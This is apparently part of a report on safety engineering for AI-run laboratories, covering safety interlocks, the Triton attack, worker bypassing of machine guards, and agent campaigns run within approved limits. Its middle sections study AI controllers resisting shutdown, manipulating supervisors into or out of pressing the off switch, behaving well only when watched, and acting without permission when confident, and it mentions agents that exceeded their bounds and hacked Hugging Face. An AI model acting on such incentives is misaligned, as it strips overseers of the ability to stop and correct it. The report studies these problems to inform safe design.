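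Two-out-of-three voting therefore handles both problems much better than a single sensor, though it is not the best arrangement for either. The logic solver can use the same kind of voting. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes three controllers whose outputs feed a voting circuit, which cuts the power when two of them signal a trip.

These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. If one in ten stuck sensors is stuck for a reason that affects all three, such as the same calibration mistake, the system misses about twice as many emergencies. A deliberate attack can be worse, because someone who can tamper with one of three identical controllers may be able to tamper with all of them, which would defeat the voting.

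### The attack on the Saudi plant

According to the FBI, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June 2017 and again in August. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on the Red Sea coast. The controllers were Triconex models made by Schneider Electric. Security researchers named the intruders' malware Triton.

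The plant worked with sulphur, which can cause an explosion if not properly controlled (Fortune, 2022). TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* quotes the US Justice Department as saying the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working. That would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down. The department's announcement, reproduced by the US defence information centre CSIAC, describes two separate emergency shutdowns.

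In December 2017 the security firm CyberX thought Iran was probably responsible for the attack, according to SecurityWeek. In March 2022 the US Department of Justice published charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. No court had tested the allegations at that point. The controllers shut the plant down without having to identify the attacker or even detect an attack.

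Staff evidently did not remove the intruders after the June shutdown, since they caused another in August. Staff probably took the first shutdown for an ordinary equipment fault, which would have been natural because spurious trips are common and attacks on safety controllers were almost unknown. But the usual response to a spurious trip is to replace a part and restart, which gives an intruder another chance.

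A laboratory should therefore be slower to restart after an unexplained stop. Before resetting the system, staff should save its records and compare the safety program with a trusted copy kept offline. This might take a morning, and they will usually find nothing wrong.

Luck may also have contributed to the shutdowns. According to a US government report quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2017), the malware "may currently have bugs" that kept it from working as intended, but its makers could have fixed them since. The case is therefore good evidence that a controller should stop when it finds a fault in itself, but weak evidence that it would notice a more competent attack. For the worst hazards, a laboratory also needs protection that has no software to alter, such as a fuse that melts when a heater gets too hot.

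### Keeping the safety network separate

After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants never to connect a laptop used on another network to the safety network without cleaning it first. It also recommended an alarm at the operators' stations whenever a safety controller was set to accept new programming, and told plants to remove the key that allows this and lock it away.

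An automated laboratory has another reason to follow this advice. Its AI controller may be able to write code and log in to many of the laboratory's computers, so it could alter a shutdown system on the same network by mistake. The controller needs a signal showing whether a heater's cut-out has tripped, but a one-way link from the shutdown system can supply it. Changing a temperature limit should require a person to go to the cabinet with a key.

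Separation can also delay runs. An engineer at home can't correct a badly chosen limit, so the run waits until somebody arrives. If this happens often, staff will want a remote connection to the safety system, and somebody may eventually install one.

### How often workers bypass guards

Publicly known attacks like Triton are rare, but workers often bypass machine guards. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied the problem in metalworking firms for Germany's accident insurers in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). They collected 940 short questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from inspectors and company safety specialists. Inspectors also filled in 202 longer ones during routine visits, when they found a bypassed device or staff told them about one.

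*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a survey in which 940 respondents estimated, on average, that 37% of protective devices were bypassed, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Company safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third. These figures are opinions, since nobody inspected a random sample of machines. DGUV, the German accident insurers' federation, published a press statement reporting that "at least 37%" of all stationary industrial machines were affected, a stronger claim than the survey supports.

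The 202 site visits can't show how common bypassing is either, because inspectors recorded only machines with a bypassed device, but they help show how it happens. According to the full DGUV report, a bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters needed no specially made or purchased tool. 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main cause. Firms tolerated the bypass in nearly 60% of cases and expected it in about 14%.

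About a quarter of the operators said bypassing the device made their work faster. Others wanted to see what the machine was doing, clear faults more efficiently or set the machine up more quickly. Just over 9% said the process required bypassing it. For roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where somebody had bypassed protection for set-up or automatic running, there was no safe way to do the job with the protection in place.

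Inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. The report attributes this difference to people coming to think something is harmless after doing it many times without an accident. In 69% of cases where somebody had bypassed a device for a particular task, they left it bypassed when the machine went back to automatic running. About 5% of operators did not know their machine had a bypassed device.

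An AI controller could easily be in the same position as those operators. If a technician bridges a door switch to clear a jam in the afternoon and forgets to remove the bridge, the controller will register the door as closed all night, even if it is open.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, from 2020 to 2022, in which 839 people estimated that 27% of machines had a bypassed safeguard. The lower figure doesn't necessarily show an improvement, because the new survey covered all industries and asked about machines instead of devices. In woodworking and metalworking firms, the estimate was nearly 40%. The most common occasion for bypassing safeguards was finding and clearing faults, which 63% of respondents named. That is a bad sign for automated laboratories, where a jammed rack or a dropped tube is one of the main reasons people enter the robot's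 enclosure.

Managers seem to make a large difference. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a bypassed safeguard in companies that tolerated the practice, compared with 23% in companies that did not. The same people reported both the tolerance and the share of bypassed machines, so some of the gap may come from how closely they had looked.

### Removing the motive

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. It defines defeating an interlock as disabling or bypassing it, by hand or with an easily found object, so that the machine is used in a way its designer did not intend. In *EN ISO 14119:2013, the standard for guard interlocking devices*, Collier (2013) reports that the 2013 edition already required a design that "minimizes the motivation for defeating the interlocking devices". The 2024 edition changed the title of the relevant chapter from "Design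 to minimize defeat possibilities" to "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat".

DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, explains how to do this. The designer first lists every task that people will perform on the machine, including cleaning and repairs, and checks whether the guard gives them a reason to bypass it. If it does, the designer changes the machine, perhaps by adding a larger window or a special operating mode that lets trained staff make adjustments safely inside the guarded area. Staff should also be able to interrupt production without losing much time or material. The guide deals with these reasons first, and then with making a bypass harder and detecting one.

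This order makes sense because a bypass can soon save more time than it takes. If a guard adds two minutes to clearing each jam, and a robot jams three times a day, an average bypass, which takes 12 minutes, makes up that time in two days. A more complicated switch that takes an hour to bypass would only extend this to ten days. Cutting the delay to a few seconds removes most of the reason to bypass the guard.

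Opening a laboratory robot's door could stop the arm but leave the incubators and coolers running. A person could then clear a jam while moving the arm slowly with a dead-man control. After a separate restart command, the software could resume the protocol at the interrupted step.

Fewer spurious trips would also weaken the motive to bypass interlocks. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, requires engineers to specify how often a safety function may trip for no reason. But *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) finds that engineers are often preoccupied with missed emergencies and unfamiliar with the concept of a spurious trip rate. A laboratory should set limits for both missed emergencies and spurious trips. With 20 interlocks that each trip falsely once a year, it would lose a run about every two and a half weeks, and its staff would soon learn which interlocks were responsible.

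### When the stop itself is in doubt

Modern interlocks check themselves for faults through what ISO 14119 describes as automatic monitoring, which triggers a response when a component becomes less able to do its job, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet. Collier gives the example of a guard switch with two contacts that should open together. If only one opens, the machine stops and will not restart while the fault remains on record. Guards that people seldom open need a test every month or every year, depending on how reliable they have to be, and the control system should stop the machine if somebody skips the test.

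The same rule would suit a laboratory. If a heater's cut-out fails its self-test, the heater should switch off even if the temperature is normal, because nothing would stop it from overheating if another fault occurred. Each safety device should also have its own connection to the monitoring system. Collier warns that when several switches share a circuit, a working switch can mask a fault in another, and the machine then restarts with less protection than its operator thinks.

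However, a system that stops whenever its self-checks find a possible fault gives an attacker an easy way to stop it. The intruders in Saudi Arabia shut down a refinery twice, even though they failed to disable the plant's protection. Shutdowns would be enough for someone who wanted only to extort money from a laboratory or ruin a competitor's samples. After repeated stops, staff might also turn off the self-checks, which would leave the laboratory exposed to a more serious attack.

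Voting partly solves this problem. If one of three sensors looks unreliable, the system can ignore it and let either of the other two cause a trip. In the example above, the system would then miss only 1 emergency in 920 and trip falsely once in five years, so the experiment could safely continue until morning. The system should trip at once if two sensors look unreliable, or if a logic solver that all three depend on does.

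Whether to stop also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a false stop ruins $5,000 worth of samples, while a fault without protection would start a fire that causes $5 million in damage. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault before the repair is more than 1 in 1,000. A heated vessel of solvent might well exceed that, but a plate of cell-free protein can't start a fire and could be left to finish.

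The most dangerous case is a shutdown that itself causes harm. If a shutdown cuts the cooling to a reacting mixture, an intruder can cause a runaway reaction just by triggering a false alarm. Shutting down when in doubt is a good default only if the laboratory can enter its safe state at any moment, even when nothing is wrong, without hurting anyone. An experiment that has no such state should not run unattended.

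## Whether an AI controller has reason to resist being stopped

Workers bypass machine guards that get in the way of their work, and an AI controller could have a similar reason to interfere with its own off switch. Even without a survival instinct, a controller whose goal is to finish a set of experiments will usually finish fewer of them if somebody switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

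Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a design problem, which they call the shutdown problem. They imagine a system with a shutdown button and look for a goal that meets five conditions:

1. The system shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds new systems only if they also obey shutdown orders.
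5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. They stress that the problem arises only when a system is capable enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking people out of pressing the button. GPT-5 had little opportunity for this at Ginkgo, where it chose only what went into each well. AutoDNA's agents are closer to the situation the paper describes because they write the code that drives the instruments.

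"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) describes a corrigible system as one that tolerates being stopped and tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least tells people about them. A corrigible controller that noticed a bridged door switch would report it, even if the bridge sped up the work.

### Paying the controller to stop

One approach is to give the controller credit for shutting down when told to. Suppose finishing an overnight run is worth 100 points to the controller, and there is a 20% chance the supervisor will stop the run. By giving up 5 points' worth of work, the controller could influence the supervisor and change that chance to either 10% or 50%. The table gives the average score for each choice.

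| Points for shutting down | Leave the supervisor alone | Make a stop less likely | Make a stop more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **80** | **85.5** | 47.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| 200 | 120 | 105.5 | 147.5 |

If the controller gets no credit for shutting down, it does best by discouraging the supervisor from stopping it. If it gets 200 points, it does best by provoking a stop. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system might deliberately cause harm so that people press the button. The controller has a reason to leave the supervisor alone only in the middle row.

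*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If such an AI escaped human control and could reach its own off switch, it would shut itself down and do nothing worse. The paper accepts that the AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious. It looks more serious in a laboratory, where the controller already operates heaters and pumps and could easily use them to alarm its supervisors into stopping it.

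The middle row works only while the run is worth 100 points. If an unexpected result raised the run's value to 300, the controller would again do better by discouraging a stop. Utility indifference, a technique from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the credit to keep the two outcomes equal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch between two goals, which the AI wants to preserve but does not want to press or stop others from pressing.

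In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system receives a compensation f for each action a:

f(a) = E[ordinary goal | no press, a] − E[shutdown goal | press, a]

E is the average score the system expects, and f is the amount added to the shutdown score to make being stopped worth exactly as much as carrying on. The system therefore won't give up any points to change the chance of a stop, but it still shuts down if somebody presses the button.

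### Where indifference fails

A system that plans as if nobody will ever press its shutdown button puts no effort into being able to stop properly. Soares and colleagues give the example of such a system writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown order.

The same could happen when a laboratory controller writes the program for a robot arm. Suppose a program that obeys stop orders makes the run worth 100 points, while one that ignores them works a little faster and makes it worth 101. An arm that kept moving during a shutdown would score −1,000 under the shutdown goal. But the compensation rises to 1,101 to cancel that penalty, so the faster program is worth 101 points whether or not anybody presses the button. The controller picks the faster program, and would do so however large the penalty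 was. For the same reason, it would not maintain equipment useful only in a shutdown, such as the battery that lets a robot cap its tubes.

Making a system indifferent to being stopped can also give it a reason to be stopped when things go badly. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Simply watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But suppose the system builds an arm that presses its stop button on tails. It considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin lands heads, so it values this plan at 10 points. A laboratory controller with the same flaw might arrange to be stopped whenever its results were disappointing, and staff could mistake this for caution.

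Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids the machinery problem but makes the system act on false beliefs and take bad bets. Researchers have since built an agent that provably meets the five conditions, but only under specified boundary conditions. A simpler partial remedy in a laboratory is to give the arm a stop that the controller's program cannot affect.

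Another approach is to penalise the system for tampering with its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues object that this rewards the system for finding some form of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They are similarly wary of relying on barriers to hold back a system with an incentive to resist. This is a good reason not to rely on barriers alone, but they are still worth having because a separate stop also protects against crashes and bad sensors.

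Soares and colleagues also raise, but do not answer, the question of what "shut down" should mean. A system halfway through constructing a building could halt its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or first take down what it has built, which might take days. The question is easier for a laboratory, because engineers can work out a safe state for each approved experiment before the controller starts.

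### What interruptions do to learning

A controller that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid being stopped, even if nobody intended it to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. If people often interrupt one activity, the program may come to treat it as less rewarding than it is.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines whether an AI that learns has reason to resist being stopped. A learner is safely interruptible if, after enough training, it behaves as well as it would have without interruptions. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates.

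Suppose a robot can do a task quickly, for a reward of 10, or slowly, for a reward of 7. Supervisors stop half of the quick runs midway, and a stopped run earns nothing. A learning rule called Sarsa values each step by the action the robot actually takes next, including one that a supervisor forces on it. Sarsa's estimate for the quick version is therefore about 5, and the robot switches to the slow one. If the robot can tell when supervisors are present, it might learn to work quickly only when they are away.

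Another rule, Q-learning, values each step by the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. The quick version keeps its value of 10, so the interruptions don't change what the robot prefers. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property. The proof holds only if people limit how often they interrupt, because the robot must finish enough quick runs to learn their value.

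However, a robot that learns nothing from interruptions also learns nothing from justified ones. If the supervisors were stopping the quick version because it spills solvent, the robot would go on preferring it until somebody changed the reward. The result also gives the robot no reason to keep its off switch working. Systems with several learners are more complicated, since each one also adapts to what the others do. Developers usually train language models by other methods, so the proof does not directly cover a controller like GPT-5.

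### Deferring to a person who may know better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a stop as information about human preferences. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either permit it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose a controller estimates that an experiment has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the laboratory and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Running it without deferring to a supervisor is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A supervisor who always judged correctly would permit only the good experiments, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. With such a supervisor, the controller has a reason to keep its off switch, rather than being indifferent to it.

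Now suppose the controller is 95% sure that the experiment is good, and the supervisor makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. Acting is worth 8.5, and deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 20 = 6.35. This controller does better by acting without permission, because the supervisor blocks many good experiments and stops few bad ones.

| Chance the experiment is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect supervisor | Defer to one who errs 30% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring is best |
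|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 6.35 | 9.5% |

The flat 30% error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, a supervisor who wrongly blocks a +10 experiment 30% of the time wrongly allows a −20 experiment only about 16% of the time. That raises the value of deferring to about 6.5, still well below 8.5.

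For a controller whose estimate follows a bell curve, they derive a general formula for Δ, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the controller's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, a measure of its uncertainty. π′ measures how much more likely the person is to permit an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the controller's best guess. The controller has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or when the person is better at telling good actions from bad ones. It has less reason to defer when it is confident that the action is good or confident that it is bad, because being overruled would then look like a mistake by its own estimate.

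An AI controller is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A supervisor woken at 3 a.m. is a much better judge than a toddler, but may still make mistakes more often than the 9.5% error rate in the table.

### Objections to the game

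The conclusion depends on the controller being uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues had already raised this objection, using the example of a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. It would still resist being turned off by people who wanted to stop it drugging them, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether the goal itself is wrong.

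Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) presents cases in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown order. CIRL, the wider theory behind the off-switch game, describes a robot that learns what a person wants by observing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrongly specified models as future work. In the example above, if a programming error turned the controller's 60% into 95%, the controller would stop deferring to the imperfect supervisor and could not detect the error from its own calculation.

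*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original game's assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The designer still has to get the beliefs right.

The basic game also assumes that the person can judge what the robot proposes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) concerns players who see only part of the situation. Suppose a controller has concluded from a sensor reading that an unusual experiment is safe, while the supervisor, who can't see the reading, would sensibly refuse every experiment of that kind. If the controller defers, a good experiment is lost even though neither of them reasoned badly. A controller that asks for permission should therefore include its evidence in the request.

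Designers could make a controller less confident than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, as a controller choosing among thousands of recipes does. In practice, a controller may also have sources of information other than the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs from those other sources and then deciding for itself.

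### Evidence from current models

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents exceeded their permitted bounds and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not involve a laboratory.

### When nobody is at the switch

All these models include a person who can press the button, but a laboratory has no such person when its supervisors are out of reach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a related case in which chance replaces the person's judgment, and the action goes ahead with probability p whatever its merits. If switching off is worth zero, deferring is worth p times the value of acting, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

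In the 60% example, if the controller treats silence as permission, asking an absent supervisor is worth −2, the same as acting. If it treats silence as refusal, asking is worth 0, the same as switching off. For the 95% controller, carrying on has an expected value of 8.5 and stopping has a value of 0, so by its own calculation it should carry on. That would be correct if the 95% were accurate, but overconfidence is one of the faults a supervisor is there to catch. People should therefore decide in advance that silence means refusal, and put that rule where the controller's estimates cannot change it.

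Safe interruptibility doesn't help here either. A robot whose learning isn't affected by interruptions will do at night whatever it would have done without supervision, including the quick task that people kept stopping during the day.

The controller can also wait, however, because a sleeping supervisor will usually be back in the morning. With a perfect supervisor, waiting is better than switching off in the 60% example as long as the delay loses less than 6 points. In the 95% example, waiting is better than acting only if the delay loses less than 1 point. A laboratory can reduce that loss by giving the robot cold storage for its samples and scheduling steps that need approval for hours when somebody is awake to give it.

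## An agent working within approved limits: the Toronto chromatography campaign

A laboratory supervisor can approve a set of actions in advance and have other software refuse everything else. The controller can then make decisions within those limits without waking the supervisor each time. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published in November 2026, Yimeng Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto report a trial of this approach on a real instrument. An AI agent measured 28 chemical samples, choosing the order and deciding which measurements to repeat. At one point it went 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher.

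### The samples and the approved limits

The samples came from an experiment on making an organic dye. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, proposed testing six oxidising systems at four strengths each, and chemists reviewed the design. With four controls, the samples filled 28 wells of a plastic plate. People mixed them by hand, let them react for 16 hours, stopped the reactions with another chemical and loaded the plate into the instrument. The agent then had to find the well with the most dye.

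The instrument combines a liquid chromatograph, which separates the substances in a sample, with a mass spectrometer, which helps identify them by mass. Each measurement, or injection, uses 0.2 microlitres of liquid.

The agent drafted the limits for its campaign from the researcher's instructions. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent could use. After the researcher approved them once, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements.

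### How a request reaches the instrument

The agent cannot send commands to the instrument. It asks for a measurement, and the request passes through a series of checks:

1. The agent process, which runs the agent's tools on the laboratory's server, checks that the emergency stop is off and that the agent has permission to act. It also compares the request with the approved limits, including the number of injections left.
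2. The backend, which manages the laboratory's records, confirms that the researcher has access to the project and that the sample exists. It then creates a record for the measurement.
3. The device service, on the instrument's own computer, reserves the instrument so that two users cannot run it at once. It checks that the method is on its approved list, that the queue has room and that the instrument is ready.
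4. After submission, the software immediately checks the instrument's status to catch a failed start.

A background program called the watcher looks for completed measurements and wakes the agent when it finds one. The agent analyses the result and requests the next well.

The software checks the method on two computers, so a single faulty check would not let an unapproved method through. But Liu and colleagues list the injection limit and the emergency stop only among the checks in the agent process. If the agent process wrongly passed a request, the device service would probably accept it if the method was approved and the instrument was free. A laboratory doing more dangerous work should repeat both checks beside the instrument.

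### Twelve refusals

The agent made 465 tool calls, which are requests to read data, run an analysis or do something in the laboratory. The software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
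| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The instrument's 20-run queue was full | 1 | Device service |

Refusals made up only 2.6% of the calls, but many calls just read or analysed data. The software refused 10 of the agent's 41 injection requests, or about one in four. After the period these figures cover, the device service refused another request because someone was running the instrument directly from the manufacturer's software.

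The agent generally responded sensibly. When it lacked permission to inject a sample, it posted the request for the researcher to review. Its instructions describe a refusal as "information to correct from rather than an error", which is good advice when a queue is full. The advice is riskier when the refusal is about safety, because the agent may look for another way to do something it should abandon. The three repeated calls show that it could also persist without correcting anything, until the software broke the loop.

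### Eight hours without a message

During the longest gap between the researcher's messages, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign record, so even if the gap began within that time, the agent worked for at least seven and a half hours of the gap without a refusal. This shows that the agent could stay within its limits for hours, but it is little evidence of whether the software would have stopped a violation.

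A gap between messages also does not show whether anybody was watching. The campaign would have continued whether the researcher was asleep or following the results on a screen, because it did not require regular responses the way a train's vigilance device does.

The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as possible failed transfers. The agent found that potassium permanganate made far more dye than the other oxidants. Three organic chemists agreed with its identification of the dye, and a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software gave the same best well.

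### A limit that works like a timer

If the researcher disappears, the agent can use up its remaining injections and then has to stop. The limit therefore works as a slow timer, and how long it runs depends on how long each injection takes.

Liu and colleagues tested different limits by replaying the experiment. A simulator gave the agent the stored result for each well it chose, and the agent had to find the best well. The table adds the longest time the instrument could run, at the simulator's assumed 15 minutes per injection, and the solvent it would pump, at 4.2 ml per seven-minute separation.

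| Injection limit | Longest run | Solvent | Replays that found the best well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 8 ml | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 17 ml | 2 of 3 |
| 8 | 2 hours | 34 ml | 3 of 3 |
| 28 | 7 hours | 118 ml | 1 of 1 |

A limit of eight injections would have been enough here and would have stopped an unsupervised agent after about two hours. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When the limit was 28, it worked through the plate in sequence and did not reach the best well until the 21st injection. That was only one replay, but it suggests that a generous limit can change how an agent works as well as how long it runs.

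However, a limit on the number of actions does not make any single action safe. Thirty unnecessary injections would waste most of a night and about an eighth of a litre of solvent. But a single wrong addition to a heated reactor could be dangerous, so each hazardous step would need its own approval or interlock.

### Changing the limit outside the approval step

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign's database record without passing through the approval step. The campaign used 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

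This change was harmless, and the person who made it was entitled to. But it happened because the approved procedure left no way to do a legitimate task, which is also why factory workers bypass machine guards. The interface needs an amendment step that shows the old and new limits and asks for approval. The database should then reject any change made another way. Otherwise, a careless colleague or an intruder could still change the limit.

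The agent also made 11 of its 31 injections before the researcher approved the campaign. Its general permission to act allowed it to submit single injections, which did not count towards the limit but still had to pass through the backend and the device service. A laboratory that relies on a limit as its default when the supervisor is absent should count every injection.

### What the emergency stop leaves running

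The researcher has four controls:

- Campaign approval sets the limits.
- The execution switch gives or withdraws the agent's general permission to act. Withdrawing it takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything.
- The Stop control cancels whatever the agent is working on at that moment.
- The emergency stop withdraws permission, refuses new submissions and keeps the watcher from waking the agent until a person releases it.

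Neither stop interrupts an injection that is already running. That was reasonable for this campaign, because the injection would be over in minutes and stopping it halfway would lose the result. But the button stops only the agent, so if the instrument were leaking or overheating, somebody would have to switch it off directly. The button needs a deliberate reset, as machinery standards require.

Liu and colleagues do not say what happens to measurements waiting in the queue when someone presses the emergency stop. The queue holds 20 runs and was full at least once. If the stop does not clear it, a full queue could keep the instrument working for about five more hours.

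The emergency stop is also a button on a screen, so unlike a hard-wired stop, it works only if its message reaches the server. If the network fails, a researcher at home cannot use it.

Nobody used the emergency stop or the Stop control during the physical campaign, so there is no evidence of how well either works on the real instrument. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have also not tested a campaign that pauses for human review when a preset condition occurs.

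### If a heartbeat is lost

The device service provides heartbeats, but Liu and colleagues mention them only once and do not say what happens if one is missing. In this design, only a new result wakes the agent during a campaign, so if the instrument, the upload or the watcher fails, the agent waits and requests nothing new. Runs already in the queue might continue.

Finished samples can safely wait, but the researcher may not discover until morning that the campaign has stopped. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), which describes an AI-run instrument that monitors fruit fly development, recommends an external heartbeat that alerts a person when the system stops reporting. It also recommends that the essential measurement continue without the agent, and that somebody be able to reach the instrument and unplug it. Continuing to measure is a good default there because the instrument only observes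 the flies, and people also score them by hand.

### Who may restart after a fault

In the Toronto system, only a person can release the emergency stop. But after an ordinary software restart, the campaign can resume by itself because the agent reads its saved records each time it starts.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more authority. It is a software layer developed in Singapore that lets AI agents operate laboratory devices by typing commands. Engineers write and review the commands in advance, and the software checks each one's name, inputs and permitted range before sending it to a device. If a device fails, the agent can read the error and, if the engineers have included a reset command, reset the device itself. A laboratory can require human approval for riskier actions, such as heating a reactor, but PUDA does not oblige it to. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA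 does not certify the safety of the chemistry or guarantee that every command is safe.

Reviewing a reset command in advance shows what it does to the device, but not whether it is safe at a particular moment. A reset that opens a gripper is harmless when the gripper is empty but may cause a spill when it holds a tube. Agilent warns that an emergency stop on its pipetting robot mid-transfer may make the volume inaccurate. A person decides whether that robot retries, whereas an agent that always retried could add the same liquid twice.

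A second Toronto system falls between these two approaches. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes RoBridge, conventional software that sits between an AI agent and a flow-chemistry robot, which runs reactions in a moving stream of liquid. The robot ran unattended overnight during a campaign of more than five days. A technician at the robot has to certify that the right vials are in place before any chemistry starts.

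If a campaign crashes, RoBridge restarts it automatically unless the fault is certain to recur, as with an impossible recipe. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, a person must step in. RoBridge saves its count of repeated faults, so restarting the server does not clear it. If the server restarts during a campaign, the robot stays in an error state until a technician recertifies the vials.

A simple calculation supports treating the second fault differently. Suppose 90% of faults are temporary, such as a dropped connection, and 5% of these return after a restart, while lasting faults always return. A new fault has a 10% chance of being lasting. If it returns after a restart, that chance rises to about 70% (0.10 ÷ 0.145), so another restart is unlikely to help.

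The person who restarts the run may not need to travel to the laboratory. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes operators controlling a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. The operators completed an interrupted transfer, replaced a missing vial holder and picked up a fallen vial. Remote control could save a night's work after a simple jam, but it requires a working network and somebody awake. A wrist camera may also miss a spill elsewhere on the bench.

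Who may restart should therefore depend on what stopped the run and how much the laboratory knows about the state of its samples:

| What stopped the run | Who should restart it |
|---|---|
| A dropped connection or similar fault, for the first time, with the samples in a known state | The controller |
| The same fault again | A person, remotely if the cameras show enough |
| A fault during a transfer or while heating a reaction | A person who has checked the samples |
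| An emergency stop or a tripped interlock | A person on site |

### What one low-hazard campaign can show

The Toronto campaign is good evidence that approved limits are practical. An agent did hours of useful work after a single approval, and the checks handled the ordinary problems of a shared instrument.

The campaign is much weaker evidence about safety. None of the 31 injections used an unapproved method, and the campaign stayed within its limit. But if the checks had let through one bad injection in every 11, a run of 31 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none. The checks also do not assess chemical hazards. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate AI agent to do this before a researcher approves the limits.

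A safe default was also easy to choose because the reactions had finished before the agent started. After almost any fault, it would have been safe to finish the current injection and start no others. Liu and colleagues next want the agent to choose mixtures for people or approved automation to prepare. A stop could then leave a reaction half finished, so the laboratory would need a safe state for each mixture.

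The stops need testing before then, and much of that testing would take little extra work. Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns with the same submission checks as the real one, and could have pressed the emergency stop once in each. If it had worked all 23 times, a failure rate above one in eight would have been unlikely. The simulator cannot show what the real instrument does with its queue, but the team could find out by loading several vials of plain solvent, pressing the stop during the first run and seeing whether the others start. Repeating the test with the network cable unplugged would show what happens when the stop order cannot get through.

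## Automatic safe responses in chemistry laboratories: Safe-SDL and Chemist Eye

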